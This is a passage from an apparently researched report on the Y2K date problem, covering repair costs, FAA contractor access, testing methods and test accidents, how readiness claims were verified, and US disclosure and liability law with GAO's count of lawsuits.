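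On the lower figure, Y2K was important to India's software boom but did not create it. Exports grew by about $1.9 billion between 1995–96 and 1998–99. Even if none of the 1995–96 revenue came from Y2K, the $560 million would account for only 29% of that growth. Exports rose by about half in 1999–2000, even as the Y2K work ran out and companies retrained their Y2K staff for electronic commerce and for converting European systems to the euro. The contracts may have mattered more for the customers they brought than for the money, though revenue figures can't show this.

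India's contracts for the repair work were worth $2.5 billion, less than 1% of the $320 billion that one research company estimated for global spending. India's share of the labour would have been larger, since Indian programmers cost less than American ones.

### Outsiders and air traffic control code

Contractors needed to see a whole program to find the dates in it. GAO's *Computer Security* (1999) examined the consequences of this access at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control.

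The FAA repaired 153 mission-critical systems. Foreign nationals employed by contractors, including Chinese, Ukrainian and Pakistani citizens, worked on 15 of them, and the FAA could not say who had worked on another four. The agency also hired two companies to check the code of 20 key systems for missed dates. One of them, Primeon, used 36 Chinese nationals to review eight systems, including the software that displays radar data to controllers. The FAA sent out complete copies of the source code, usually by express mail.

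FAA policy allowed contractors to use foreign workers but required background checks on all contractors' staff, whatever their nationality. Neither the FAA nor Primeon had checked the 36 reviewers, and the FAA's Y2K office did not know about the requirement. A standard contract clause also required contractors' staff who were likely to work at an FAA site to be US citizens, permanent residents or holders of the appropriate work visa. FAA employees disagreed about whether the clause was compulsory, so it may have been missing from some of the Y2K contracts.

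The reviewers had only copies of the code and could not alter the working systems, but they could have kept quiet about a fault they found or studied the code for weaknesses to exploit later. The people who repaired and tested the software had more opportunity to do harm, because a malicious change would have been hard to pick out among so many legitimate ones. GAO found no tampering, but it had not looked for any. FAA officials said that five layers of protection made the risk of intrusion extremely low. Nextgov's *GAO urges response on FAA security* (2000) reported a year later that the FAA still had to assess the vulnerability of the critical systems that foreign nationals had worked on.

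The FAA's case shows that the deadline created a risk that no budget accounted for. Agencies had to quickly give many people they did not know access to their most important software, so a repair meant to prevent one shared failure could have made another possible.

### The falling price of a line of code

Managers usually estimated repair costs by counting lines of code. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, estimates in 1996 ran from $1 to $2 a line for business software on mainframes, and forecasters expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, the price fell to a few cents as automated tools became fast and accurate. Repairing an accounting program of 300,000 lines would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the 1996 price, more than $1.2 million at the forecast price, and $9,000 at three cents a line.

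Early estimates of the cost per line varied widely. One Gartner estimate in Sandler's collection was $3.6 million to $4.8 million for a company with 8,000 programs of 1,500 lines each, or 30 to 40 cents a line. Young remembers published projections from 50 cents to $3 a line, and adds that many companies could not track their spending closely enough to know what they had paid per line.

The few cents probably paid for the automated repair and little else. Young puts testing at 50% to 80% of the total effort. If a complete job cost $1 a line and testing took half of that, testing alone would still cost 50 cents a line even if a tool made the repair for free. Testing also became faster in 1999, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, but the whole job could have cost a few cents only if testing had become enormously cheaper.

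Young's *Reflection on Y2K* also describes a worse experience than the centre's. Automated tools "typically fell somewhat short of expectations" and left more manual work than managers had planned for. Contractors raised their prices as the deadline approached, and some stopped taking orders. Both accounts can be true, because a late customer with ordinary COBOL and a good tool could pay very little, while one with poor documentation and unusual software had to bid against everyone else for the same few experts.

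Because prices fell, organisations and countries that started late paid lower prices, which is one reason why spending differed so much between countries. If everybody had waited, the cheap and accurate tools of 1999 might not have existed, because suppliers improved them by selling earlier versions and seeing where the tools failed.

### What the whole effort cost

Nobody added up the cost of Y2K from actual accounts. The published totals are estimates, and they cover different groups of spenders.

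| Estimate by | Reported by | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | Senate committee | $8.34 billion | US federal government |
| Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce | About $100 billion | US government and businesses |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | Senate committee | $134 billion | United States |
| Gartner | Senate committee | $150–225 billion | United States |
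| IY2KCC | International Y2K Cooperation Center | $200 billion | Private organisations worldwide |
| Gartner | Young | $300 billion | Worldwide |
| IDC, a market research company | Senate committee | $320 billion | Worldwide, including the $134 billion for the United States |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | Senate committee | $500 billion | Worldwide |

The federal figure is the most reliable because agencies had to report their Y2K spending to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. It was also much lower than people had feared. *The Year 2000 Problem* (1996), a Government Executive article mainly about federal computers, had warned of a $30 billion problem. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money, about a third of it for the Defense Department.

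The Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, published in November 1999, estimated total US spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. Spending began as early as 1995 and peaked at about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. The department called its methods conservative, which may be why IDC's US figure is a third higher and Gartner's top US figure is more than twice as high.

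The worldwide totals differ just as much. The IY2KCC's $200 billion excludes government spending, but that can hardly explain the $120 billion gap with IDC's total, since the US federal government spent only $8.34 billion. The two organisations must have made different assumptions about what private companies spent. The *Newsweek* figure of $500 billion is the highest and the least well supported, because it is one journalist's estimate. The evidence doesn't support a range much narrower than $200 billion to $500 billion.

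The cost of Y2K repairs was hard to estimate, partly because it was unclear what to count. A salaried programmer who spent a year on Y2K cost the employer nothing extra in cash, but did no other work that year. The Senate committee noted that a large share of the spending came out of existing computer budgets. The Department of Commerce still regarded this spending as a real cost to the economy, because nearly everyone who could work already had a job, and the money and labour would otherwise have gone into consumption or more productive investment.

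Replacement systems made the totals even harder to interpret. The department pointed out that some Y2K spending only brought forward purchases that would have happened anyway. A company that had planned to buy a $10 million accounting system in 2002 but bought it in 1999 might report the full $10 million as a Y2K expense. The date problem would have cost it closer to three years' interest on that money, and it would have had a better system three years early. The published figures therefore probably overstate what the date problem cost, though nobody knows how much of the $100 billion went to such early purchases.

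## Testing systems and proving readiness

A repair could introduce new errors, so owners had to test every system they changed. In 1999, GAO put testing at 50% to 70% of a project's time and resources, close to Young's estimate. Even a well-tested system was of limited use if nobody outside the organisation could tell that it was ready. Customers, partners and governments mostly had to judge readiness from other people's statements.

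### From one program to a whole service

GAO sent agencies a draft testing guide in June 1998. Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998) lists the guide's five steps, beginning with the infrastructure for testing. In the second step, unit testing, programmers ran one repaired piece of software on its own. Integration testing then checked that the pieces worked together. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999) describes acceptance testing, in which the agency ran the entire system and its interfaces with operational data.

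The last step was the end-to-end test, which followed a transaction through every system that handled it, whoever owned them. At a House Committee on Ways and Means hearing in February 1999, the chairman, Bill Archer, gave the example of a retirement benefit (*Year 2000 Conversion Efforts and Implications for Beneficiaries and Taxpayers*, 2001). The payment depended on computers at the Social Security Administration, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the pensioner's bank. If any of the four misread a date, the pensioner might not be paid.

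Tests of single systems could easily miss that two partners used different pivot years. An end-to-end test could reveal the mismatch, but only if the test data included a year between the two pivots.

End-to-end tests were also hard to run. GAO warned that errors would be difficult to trace because many systems in a chain would have changed at once. Agencies had to choose which links to test. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the Department of Housing and Urban Development ranked its links by risk, then tested the riskiest and all those with outside partners, using both current and future dates. For each main military mission, the Pentagon traced the path that information took, which it called a "thin line", and tested the systems along it. It reported 31 major end-to-end tests, 36 operational evaluations and 56 large integration tests.

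The Pentagon finished its Y2K testing late. In July 1999, Government Executive's *GAO* (1999) reported that the Pentagon had less than six months left to test thousands of systems and no time to repeat a test that proved ineffective. In October, the General Accounting Office (GAO) was still asking for the Pentagon's plans to test 31 mission-critical systems end to end.

### Setting the clock forward

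The basic method was the clock-forward test, a more careful version of what Peter de Jager had done to his own computer. A team copied the software and some of its data to a separate machine, isolated from the working systems. They first ran it with the current date to check that the repair had not broken anything. Then they set the clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, waited for the date to change, entered some transactions, and compared the output with answers they had worked out beforehand. They also had to restart the machine, because some computers lost the correct date only when switched off. They repeated the test for other dates.

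| Date | Why testers tried it |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1999 | The year became 99, which some programs used to mark the end of a file |
| 9 September 1999 | Some programs might take 9/9/99 for a similar marker |
| 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000 | The rollover |
| 28 February to 1 March 2000 | Some software would skip the leap day |
| 31 December 2000 | Some software would not expect a 366th day |

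Three weeks before the rollover, Anderson (1999) wrote in *The Millennium Bug* that the two 1999 dates had both passed "without even a ripple". The leap day did disrupt some systems. On 29 February 2000, Louisiana's system for checking patients' eligibility for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, rejected the date as invalid and was out of service for about ten hours. The state had other ways to check eligibility, so it believed that no patient should have gone without care.

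Testers had to do more than change the clock. A Microsoft checklist included sorting records from before and after the rollover to 2000, restoring a backup made before it, and connecting to a machine that had the wrong year. It also included looking for old files in which 00 or 99 had a special meaning, such as "never expire".

Commercial software often stops working when its licence runs out, which could interfere with the test. If a licence was valid until June 1999, the program might refuse to start with the clock set to 2000, and the testers would not learn whether it handled dates correctly.

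A more serious danger was damage to live data. InformIT pointed out that IBM systems used day 365 of year 99 as a code for files to be kept permanently. Once the clock passed that day, 31 December 1999, the system could treat those files as expired. This would do no harm on an isolated copy, but a working system might delete records that the owner had meant to keep. GAO reported that a date error had already made one Defense Logistics Agency system deactivate 90,000 items of stock, which took staff 400 hours to correct.

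Testing systems in isolation protected the data but did not test the connections between systems. The main computer that shut down in the 1997 military exercise would have passed a test on its own.

Some owners tested programs without changing the machine's clock, using a tool that gave a program a false current date. CFO's *Testing the Code* put the price of such a tool at $10,000 to $30,000. It could not test the clock itself.

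A test result applied only to the version tested, since any later change could undo a repair. *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, November 1999) reported that many agencies had therefore banned system changes until well into the new year.

### Tests that caused failures

Unlike a payroll program, a sewage works could not be copied for testing, so cities had to test the one they were using. In June 1999, Los Angeles tested the emergency generator at its Tillman plant as part of its Y2K preparations. Faulty software closed a gate on a sewage pipe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *City Council Demands Report on Sewage Spill* (1999), and about 4 million gallons of raw sewage flowed into a park. BuildingGreen's *Y2K Environmental Problems* (1999) traced the malfunction to a programming error made in 1985. None of the sewage reached the Los Angeles River, and health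 officials thought the danger to the public was small.

Grist mentioned two other accidents during Y2K tests. Computers at a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania crashed for seven hours, and in Perth, Australia, large quantities of chemicals went into water by mistake.

The Tillman error had apparently gone unnoticed for 14 years. A real power cut would probably have closed the same gate, perhaps on a night when staff had other emergencies. In that sense the test succeeded, though it did some harm to the park. Three accidents are too few to show how often tests went wrong, but they help to explain why some owners preferred to ask the supplier rather than run a test.

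### What counted as proof

People also had to agree on what to prove. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US nuclear plants, distinguished "compliant" systems, which handled all dates accurately, from "ready" ones, which would keep working correctly. One medical recorder at Cambridge University would print the wrong date on its tapes, but doctors interpreted the tapes immediately and filed only their own reports, so the recorder was ready but not compliant.

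Evidence of readiness came from four main sources, and each could miss something.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's own report | What the people closest to the system believed | Tests that nobody had done |
| Supplier's statement | Results for a product whose code the buyer could not see | The buyer's own version, settings and connections |
| Independent verification | Whether tests took place and supported the claim | Faults outside the tests or code examined |
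| Regulator's examination | Whether a whole firm had met a required standard | Problems the firm's managers did not know about |

Owners' reports were the easiest evidence to get, but early ones could be badly wrong. Route Fifty's *IG* (1999) describes an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general of the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which oversaw nuclear stockpile testing. The agency had reported 13 systems as ready but had tested only three, one of them mission-critical. In an earlier audit of 430 mission-critical systems across the Defense Department, the inspector general had found that only 25% had been tested before managers certified them.

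These managers had not necessarily lied. The weapons agency's acting director replied that the first version of the Pentagon's plan had not required testing and that "systems could be self-certified with the aid of a checklist." The total number of certified systems therefore included some that managers had certified on the basis of a checklist.

Independent checks overturned many such claims. At the end of 1998, the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 54 Medicare systems run by outside contractors were compliant. An independent contractor had such serious reservations about them that GAO counted none of the 54 as ready. The department also withdrew its claim for four Indian Health Service systems because a reviewer found that their data exchanges were not compliant.

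Reviewers usually worked from records. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (1999) chose systems that bureaus had already reported as compliant and that seemed most important, then read the test plans, test cases and results. Such a review could raise confidence in a system, but its value depended on the quality of the original tests. The Department of Energy found it especially useful to have outsiders check the source code.

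A regulator could also punish a firm that was not ready. *Policy for Regulatory Actions for Licensees of Nuclear Power Plants* (Travers, 1999) proposed that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could go as far as ordering a shutdown if a plant missed the 1 July deadline. All 103 operating plants then reported that no Y2K problem directly affected their safety systems, though 35 admitted that they still had work to do on other systems (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Nuclear Power Plants Report Safety Systems Are Y2K Ready*, 1999). The plants wrote these reports themselves, but their managers knew that the commission would assess them.

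Bank supervisors had similar powers, but managers who were themselves mistaken could still mislead examiners. Anderson had heard a rumour that at least one large British bank was misleading itself about its readiness, and so probably its regulators too. He had no proof, but he knew from working in the industry that chief executives often heard bad news about software only just before the disaster.

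### Why supplier letters were often worthless

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, sat on the university's Y2K committee. The university had more than 100 departments and institutes, whose equipment ranged from office computers to particle accelerators. Each department listed its systems, tested the critical ones, and asked suppliers about those that were impossible or risky to test.

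Anderson thought the replies gave "no bankable assurance at all". In a typical letter, the supplier said that it believed its products were compliant but could not be certain, offered no warranty, and depended like everyone else on electricity and telephones. Lawyers seemed to have written these letters to protect suppliers from being sued over definite promises that proved false. Fear of lawsuits had a similar effect in the United States, where Congress gave readiness statements some legal protection in October 1998.

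A useful letter would have named the exact model and software version, the dates tested and the results. Without those details, the buyer learned little. Cambridge had experts who could take embedded systems apart and work out how they functioned, but even they examined none this way. The suppliers of Cambridge's most expensive equipment did provide software repairs, which Anderson attributed to the same fear of being sued. Customers could at least install and test these repairs.

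The letters also wasted effort, because hundreds of British hospitals and research institutes had to ask the same manufacturers the same questions. Britain's Medical Devices Agency refused to collect the answers centrally, arguing that it could not check every model and that spreading unverified claims would be irresponsible. The worry was reasonable, but it meant that each hospital had to assess the same unverified claims on its own. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs set up a shared clearinghouse for medical equipment, which received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999. The International Y2K Cooperation Center later found that detailed lists of medical devices had helped those with access to them focus their work.

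### Grading the federal government

Starting in May 1997, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required the major departments and agencies to report their progress every quarter. The share of mission-critical systems they described as compliant rose from 21% that month to 35% in February 1998, 92% in March 1999 and 99.9% in December 1999.

Congressman Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, graded agencies' progress on school-style report cards. The grades were easier to understand and more embarrassing than a table of repair phases. The Department of Energy said the report cards got senior managers' attention and motivated them to do better.

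The grades and percentages were only as reliable as the information behind them. In March 1998, GAO complained that OMB relied mostly on reports that nobody had consistently checked. OMB had also not defined what completing each phase required, so an agency could report that it had finished testing when it had not. Horn had raised similar concerns with OMB in December 1997. By August 1998, GAO had found that some of the statuses reported to OMB were wrong.

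GAO could not check some claims about readiness. In 1999, an official at the General Services Administration told GAO that 70% of data exchanges between federal and state governments were compliant. The official would not provide evidence, and the agency would not let GAO see its database.

In November 1999, the Clinton administration reported that 99% of mission-critical systems were fixed. John Koskinen of the President's Council said fewer than ten still needed work, mostly at the Pentagon. This figure deserved more trust than those of 1998 because auditors had spent another year checking the claims. But it counted individual systems rather than whole services. OMB had also identified 43 "high-impact" programs, such as Medicare and food stamps, and by 15 October agencies had finished testing only 17 of them with outside partners. The other 26 might well have been ready, but nobody had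 yet shown it by testing the whole service.

### Why overstatement did not win out

The IY2KCC concluded that national coordinators had almost always predicted the outcome more accurately than outside organisations. It said coordinators were cautious because they would have to answer for the results and did not want the public to feel misled, though outsiders tended to dismiss their statements as self-serving. Outsiders were also using information that was weeks or months old, while most countries were finishing their repairs. When some outsiders worried about Russian gas, the Finnish gas company, which depended on it completely, publicly and correctly predicted that supplies would continue.

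Several facts weaken this finding. The IY2KCC existed to support the coordinators, and it let them review its report before publication. The report backed the claim with examples, not a tally of forecasts. Since little went wrong anywhere, everyone who predicted few problems was right, including any coordinator who had no good evidence. The coordinators' correct predictions therefore show that the outsiders were too pessimistic, but not how much the coordinators knew.

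It also seems to conflict with the false reports that auditors found in Washington. Timing probably explains much of the difference. A manager who completed a checklist in early 1998 had almost two years to make the claim true, whereas everyone would know within a few weeks whether a coordinator who declared a country ready in November 1999 was right. Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, told Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that the breakthrough came when people realised that programs would stop and managers would be held accountable.

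Audits also made it riskier to exaggerate progress early on. Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998) reported that the number of the Pentagon's critical systems at least two months behind schedule had jumped from nine to 51 in one quarter. Officials attributed the increase partly to a new "candor and openness". At the time, the inspector general had been publishing a series of critical reports.

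Admitting a problem could bring in money, so not everyone gained by claiming to be ready. Federal agencies could apply to the emergency fund for repairs they discovered late. At Cambridge, one department asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom, and some departments said they needed to replace computers when others said the same models only needed their dates reset.

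## US law on disclosure and lawsuits

Suppliers sent vague letters like those Cambridge received because any definite answer carried a legal risk. Customers could sue a supplier over a promise that proved false, or use its admission of a fault against it in court. A company that warned others about another firm's equipment risked being sued for defamation. Competitors that met to compare test results could appear to be colluding, which antitrust law forbids.

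In July 1998, the White House sent Congress a bill to protect people who shared Y2K information "in good faith" from liability claims based on it, according to the stated purpose quoted in Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*. President Clinton signed the resulting law in October. The Y2K Act of July 1999 went much further by limiting lawsuits over the Y2K failures themselves. Clinton threatened to veto it before he signed it.

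### What a company could safely disclose

The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (Public Law 105-271, 1998) protected almost any communication about Y2K, even a phone call about a test result, as a "year 2000 statement". A "readiness disclosure" received extra protection, but it had to be in writing, be labeled as such, and concern the company's own systems, products or services.

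The extra protection limited what a court could accept as evidence. If a manufacturer sent out a labelled letter saying that its pump controller would stop at the rollover, a customer who later sued couldn't use the letter to prove that the controller was faulty, and needed other evidence, such as a test. The customer could still use the letter to argue that the manufacturer had announced it would break a contract. A court could also withdraw the protection if the manufacturer had used the letter in bad faith.

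Anyone who sued over a false year 2000 statement had to show that it concerned something important, and that the speaker knew it was false, meant to mislead, or was reckless, not merely careless, about its accuracy. The plaintiff had to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Defamation plaintiffs had to prove to the same standard that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth.

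A company could pass on somebody else's statement if it did not intend to mislead, did not know the statement was false, and warned readers that it had not checked the statement. This rule helped organizations that collected suppliers' answers in one place, such as the US clearinghouse for medical equipment.

Until 14 July 2001, companies could also cooperate on preventing Y2K failures without breaking antitrust law, as long as they had no other purpose. They still could not fix prices, divide up a market or boycott anyone.

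Information given to the government had separate protection if the agency labelled its request a "special year 2000 data gathering request". Without the company's consent, the agency could not then publish the answers, pass them to third parties or use them in a civil suit. It could still obtain the same facts through its other legal powers and use facts obtained that way. Rules for sharing reports of AI incidents also have to settle who may use the information a company volunteers.

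The act left regulators' enforcement powers intact. It did not apply when consumers sued over what a seller had told them in an advertisement, or when investors sued under securities law over statements in a company's official filings. Disclosure was also voluntary. A cautious lawyer might still have advised a supplier to keep its letters vague, because a customer who learned of a fault could then run a test to prove it.

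### What companies had to tell investors

Publicly traded companies had less choice, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, already required them to tell investors about known risks that might seriously affect the business. Yet only 10% of annual reports filed in the first four months of 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000", according to the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998). The share rose to 70% after the SEC's staff issued more specific guidance in January 1998. But the staff read the filings of 1,023 companies and found that many gave investors too little detail.

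In its August 1998 statement, the commission told companies when to report and what to include. A company had to report if it had not finished assessing its own systems and its important suppliers and customers. It also had to report if Y2K could seriously harm the business, judged without assuming its repairs would work. The SEC expected nearly every company to meet one of these tests, and its chairman wrote to more than 9,000 of them. Each report was to cover the company's readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans, including its "most reasonably likely worst case" scenarios.

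A 1995 law gave some protection to forecasts in these reports if the company added warnings specific to its own situation. The company lost the protection if it knew the forecast was false.

The SEC also told companies that if Y2K had made them replace a computer system early, they should normally report the replacement as a Y2K cost, even if they had already planned to buy it. This practice probably inflated published totals of Y2K spending.

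Stockbrokers had to file a form on their Y2K preparations by 31 August 1998. In October, the SEC (1998) charged 37 firms with failing to file all or part of it. Nineteen settled at once for $5,000, $15,000 or $25,000 each, a total of $235,000. A self-regulatory body for brokers took action against another 59 for filing late. Most of these firms were tiny, according to InvestmentNews' *FED COMPUTER RULES MAY PUNCH LITTLE GUYS*, and some felt that regulators had singled them out. One broker's firm was fined $5,000, about a quarter of what he earned in a year. He said he had asked the SEC for help with the questions but got none.

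The penalties were small, but the SEC could later threaten to close firms that were not ready. Financial Planning's *Brokers, Transfer Agents Said to be Y2K Ready* reported that by the final deadline of 15 November 1999, all 8,300 registered broker-dealers had told the SEC they were ready.

### The limits on lawsuits

The *Y2K Act* (1999), Public Law 106-37, applied to suits filed after 1 January 1999 over failures that occurred, or might occur, before 2003. Before suing for damages, a customer had to send the supplier a certified letter describing the fault, the harm and the remedy sought. The supplier had 30 days to answer. If it offered a repair or mediation, the customer had to wait another 60 days. *Distributing Liability* (Mulvin, 2020) describes this as a 90-day grace period for all companies, but a supplier that ignored the letter got only 30 days.

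The act also changed how defendants shared damages in claims other than breach of contract. Suppose a faulty controller ruins $1 million worth of food in a warehouse, and a jury finds its manufacturer 20% responsible and its installer 80%. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, the warehouse owner could collect the whole $1 million from the manufacturer. Under the act, the manufacturer would owe $200,000. It might also have to cover part of the installer's share if the installer could not pay, and it would be liable for the full amount if it had knowingly committed fraud or meant to cause the harm.

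A business that suffered no physical damage generally could not recover financial losses, such as lost sales, through a negligence claim unless a contract provided for it. Date faults were more likely to corrupt records than to damage equipment, so this rule may have protected suppliers more than the better-known limit on punitive damages did.

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant. The act capped them at $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was less, but only for individuals worth no more than $500,000 and organisations with fewer than 50 full-time employees. The cap did not apply if the defendant had specifically intended to injure the plaintiff. A large software company had no cap, but plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence to win punitive damages from it.

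The act allowed a class action over a defective product, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, only if the defect was serious for most members of the group. It also let federal courts hear many class actions that would otherwise have stayed in state courts. Suits with fewer than 100 members did not qualify, nor did those that involved less than $10 million and sought no punitive damages. The federal-court rule covers only class actions, although Mulvin writes that the act compelled most lawsuits to go to federal court.

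Plaintiffs could not recover losses they could reasonably have avoided using information they had or should have had. This gave suppliers another reason to publish warnings and remedies, because they could then argue that customers should have acted on them.

Congress excluded claims for personal injury and wrongful death from the Y2K Act's limits on lawsuits. A patient hurt by a faulty medical device could sue as before, so manufacturers still had a strong legal reason to repair equipment that could injure people.

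### Why plaintiffs rarely won

Forecasts of Y2K litigation varied widely. Mulvin quotes a Gartner forecast of $1 trillion in damages, while Kaner (1998), in *Y2K, HOW CAN I SUE THEE?*, reports that some of the lawyers consulted expected virtually no litigation.

In 1997, the owners of Produce Palace, a gourmet grocer in Warren, Michigan, filed what is usually described as the first Y2K lawsuit. Customers had started paying in 1995 with credit cards that expired in 00, and the store's 11 cash registers kept failing. Time reports 200 or more service calls before the suit. The court dismissed the owners' contract claims against the manufacturer, which said it had sold the equipment only to a dealer, but the manufacturer still paid most of the settlement. The settlement totaled $260,000 according to Time and $250,000 according to Mulvin.

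Produce Palace could point to real losses, but most early plaintiffs sued before anything had gone wrong. The claimant lost every decided case that *Battling over the Bug* (Sang, 2000) found, often for lack of any damage. Waiting for the software to fail was no safer, since many warranties lasted only 90 days. One New York court rejected a claim because the defect would not appear until two years after the warranty ran out. A hotel's owners had bought a reservation system in 1992 that couldn't accept bookings for 2000, but they sued after the four-year limit for such claims had passed.

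Some suits still seem to have produced repairs. Intuit customers complained that older versions of Quicken could not handle online banking after 1999 and that they would have to buy a new version. Soon after the first suit, Intuit promised to fix the older programs for free, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Year 2000 Bug Is Likely to Infest Courtrooms Now*. Courts later dismissed several of the suits because the customers had not yet lost anything. The company Medical Manager settled class actions by giving customers free upgrades.

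After the rollover, two senators asked GAO to count the cases. GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) identified 95 suits that raised Y2K issues, 53 of them filed too early for the act to apply. Of the other 42, only one dated from 2000, and it was against an insurer. The count may have missed some suits, since only two states could search their records for Y2K cases.

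Parties had invoked the Y2K Act in 18 cases, and in 15 of these the defendant did so first. Eight of the 18 had ended by the time of GAO's review. Five ended in settlements, one plaintiff withdrew, a court dismissed another's case, and the last plaintiff ended up owing the defendant money. These are some of the 18:

| Plaintiff and defendant | Complaint | Position in 2000, according to GAO |
|---|---|---|
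| Three healthcare organisations v. Keane | Hospital software costing about $300,000 per customer could not handle dates after 1999 | Class action rejected because it had at most 81 members; trial set for 2001 |
| Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority v. Ericsson | Ericsson would not update communications equipment guaranteed for 15 years | Authority ordered to pay Ericsson about $944,000 in overdue payments |
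| Vernis & Bowling v. Nortel | Nortel charged for repairs to phone systems; it said the fault affected only five minor reports | Settled after the judge ordered mediation |
| Elbert v. Packard Bell | Users had to enter the date every time they started the computer | Dismissed, then settled as the plaintiff began an appeal |
| Liberation Publications v. Executone and others | Sellers could charge customers $6,000 each for a required repair | Mediation had failed; case still pending |

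### Asking insurers to pay for repairs

Some of the largest claims were over repair costs rather than system failures. Companies that had paid for their own repairs tried to recover the money from their insurers, and GAO found 11 suits about insurance. GTE, a telephone company, claimed $381 million. Xerox had estimated its Y2K costs at $183 million. Both had property insurance that covered the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of computer data or software, and they argued that this included the date problem. Xerox's insurer replied that the repairs were a normal business expense.

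Part of the dispute was over what counted as an insured event. *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*, from the Society of Actuaries, explains that an "all risk" policy covers anything it doesn't exclude, so a policy that did not mention Y2K might seem to cover it. Insurers had tried to prevent this by adding exclusions. Mulvin quotes one so broad that it could have excluded almost any error in a stored date or time.

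In November 1999, a New York judge ruled that the Y2K Act did not apply to Xerox's dispute with its insurer. The ruling settled which procedure to follow, but not whether the policy covered the repairs. The GTE and Xerox cases were still pending in 2000, when GAO last saw their records. In another case, insurers argued that the retailer Kmart had spent its money to comply with the 1998 disclosure act, but the act did not require any repairs.

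### Did the threat of lawsuits help or hinder repair?

Supporters of the 1999 act feared that lawsuits would take money and skilled people away from repairs. Congress stated in the act that the cost of defending even weak cases was making some experts avoid Y2K projects. The US Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of about 90 industry representatives in favour of the law. The Chamber also wanted broader limits on lawsuits, so its support was not evidence that Y2K needed special treatment.

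Opponents thought companies would repair their products faster if they expected to pay for failures. The president of the Association of Trial Lawyers of America, whose members stood to earn fees from such suits, said the law would discourage repairs. In *Computerworld*, Paul Gillin objected to rescuing suppliers that had ignored warnings since the late 1970s. The White House worried that a law limiting lawsuits would make the public think the country was not ready. Mulvin's account suggests that politics strongly influenced the outcome, since both parties were competing for the support of technology companies.

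Intuit's promise of a free fix gives the opponents some support, though the company may have been planning one anyway. Fear of liability could also lead to waste. The economist John Quiggin has argued that it caused overspending on Y2K.

Supporters and critics of the act still disagreed after the lawsuits were counted. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had requested the count with a colleague, told IT World Canada that big companies had mostly used the act "to delay or sidetrack relief to consumers". Harris Miller of the Information Technology Association of America said it had kept companies from being "sidetracked into a legal firestorm". Defendants did invoke the act far more often than plaintiffs, but that is to be expected of a law written to protect them. The small number of suits is weak evidence for Miller's view, because few systems failed and most customers had nothing to sue over. The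 act may also have led parties to settle disputes before going to court, but GAO could not find out how many customers had sent the required letters or what came of them.

According to SCL's *Y2K Revisited*, Britain passed no special Y2K liability law and never adopted a draft procedure for handling disputes before they reached court. Sang, writing just before the rollover, found no decided cases there. This suggests that a country could avoid a flood of early suits without such a law, though the comparison with the United States is rough because class actions were much less common in Britain.

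The 1999 act probably came too late to have much effect on how much repair was done. Clinton signed it less than six months before the rollover, when most large organisations had long since committed their money and staff. In most of the 18 cases GAO examined, the customer wanted the supplier to pay for an upgrade or a replacement, so the act's main effect may have been on who paid for the work.

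## How governments coordinated and watched the date change

Neither American law required companies to repair anything. Governments still needed to know whether electricity, telephones and payments would work in January 2000, and in the United States private companies ran most of those services. The US and British governments both set up small coordinating bodies that relied mainly on persuasion. For the date change, they added reporting systems meant to identify failures within hours.

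### A council without power over industry

Senator Robert Bennett suggested a Y2K "czar" three months before President Clinton created the President's Council, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which Bennett later chaired. Executive Order 13073, reproduced in the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), established the council and required every department to send it an official with enough authority to commit the department's resources. Agencies were only required to "cooperate" with the private operators of banks, telephone networks and power plants.

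Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998) reported that an industry association welcomed the council but could not tell how much authority it would have. The council's chairman, John Koskinen, started with two professional staff and one assistant. Government Executive (1998) described his planned work as outreach, coordination and "jawboning", and he told Congress he would not duplicate what OMB was already doing.

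Koskinen had the most influence inside the government. By July 1998 he had met the heads of 43 agencies and was joining monthly management meetings at the six furthest behind, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998). He wanted them to put Y2K ahead of all other computer work. Congress helped by postponing parts of a tax reform that would have occupied programmers at the Internal Revenue Service, and the agency that ran Medicare put off some changes for the same reason.

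Koskinen reached private companies through agencies' existing contacts. The President's Council set up more than 25 sector groups, each led by one or more federal agencies, and GAO counted over 250 outside organisations that worked with them. The Department of Energy, for example, worked through the North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, to follow power companies' progress and address their worries about privacy and competition. In 1999 the President's Council published four summaries of the groups' findings.

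The council could also check on the states, which run many federal benefit programs. Officials listed all the data exchanges between federal and state computers and began testing them in 1998. These tests were better evidence than a questionnaire because, as Koskinen pointed out, if an exchange worked, the systems at both ends probably worked too.

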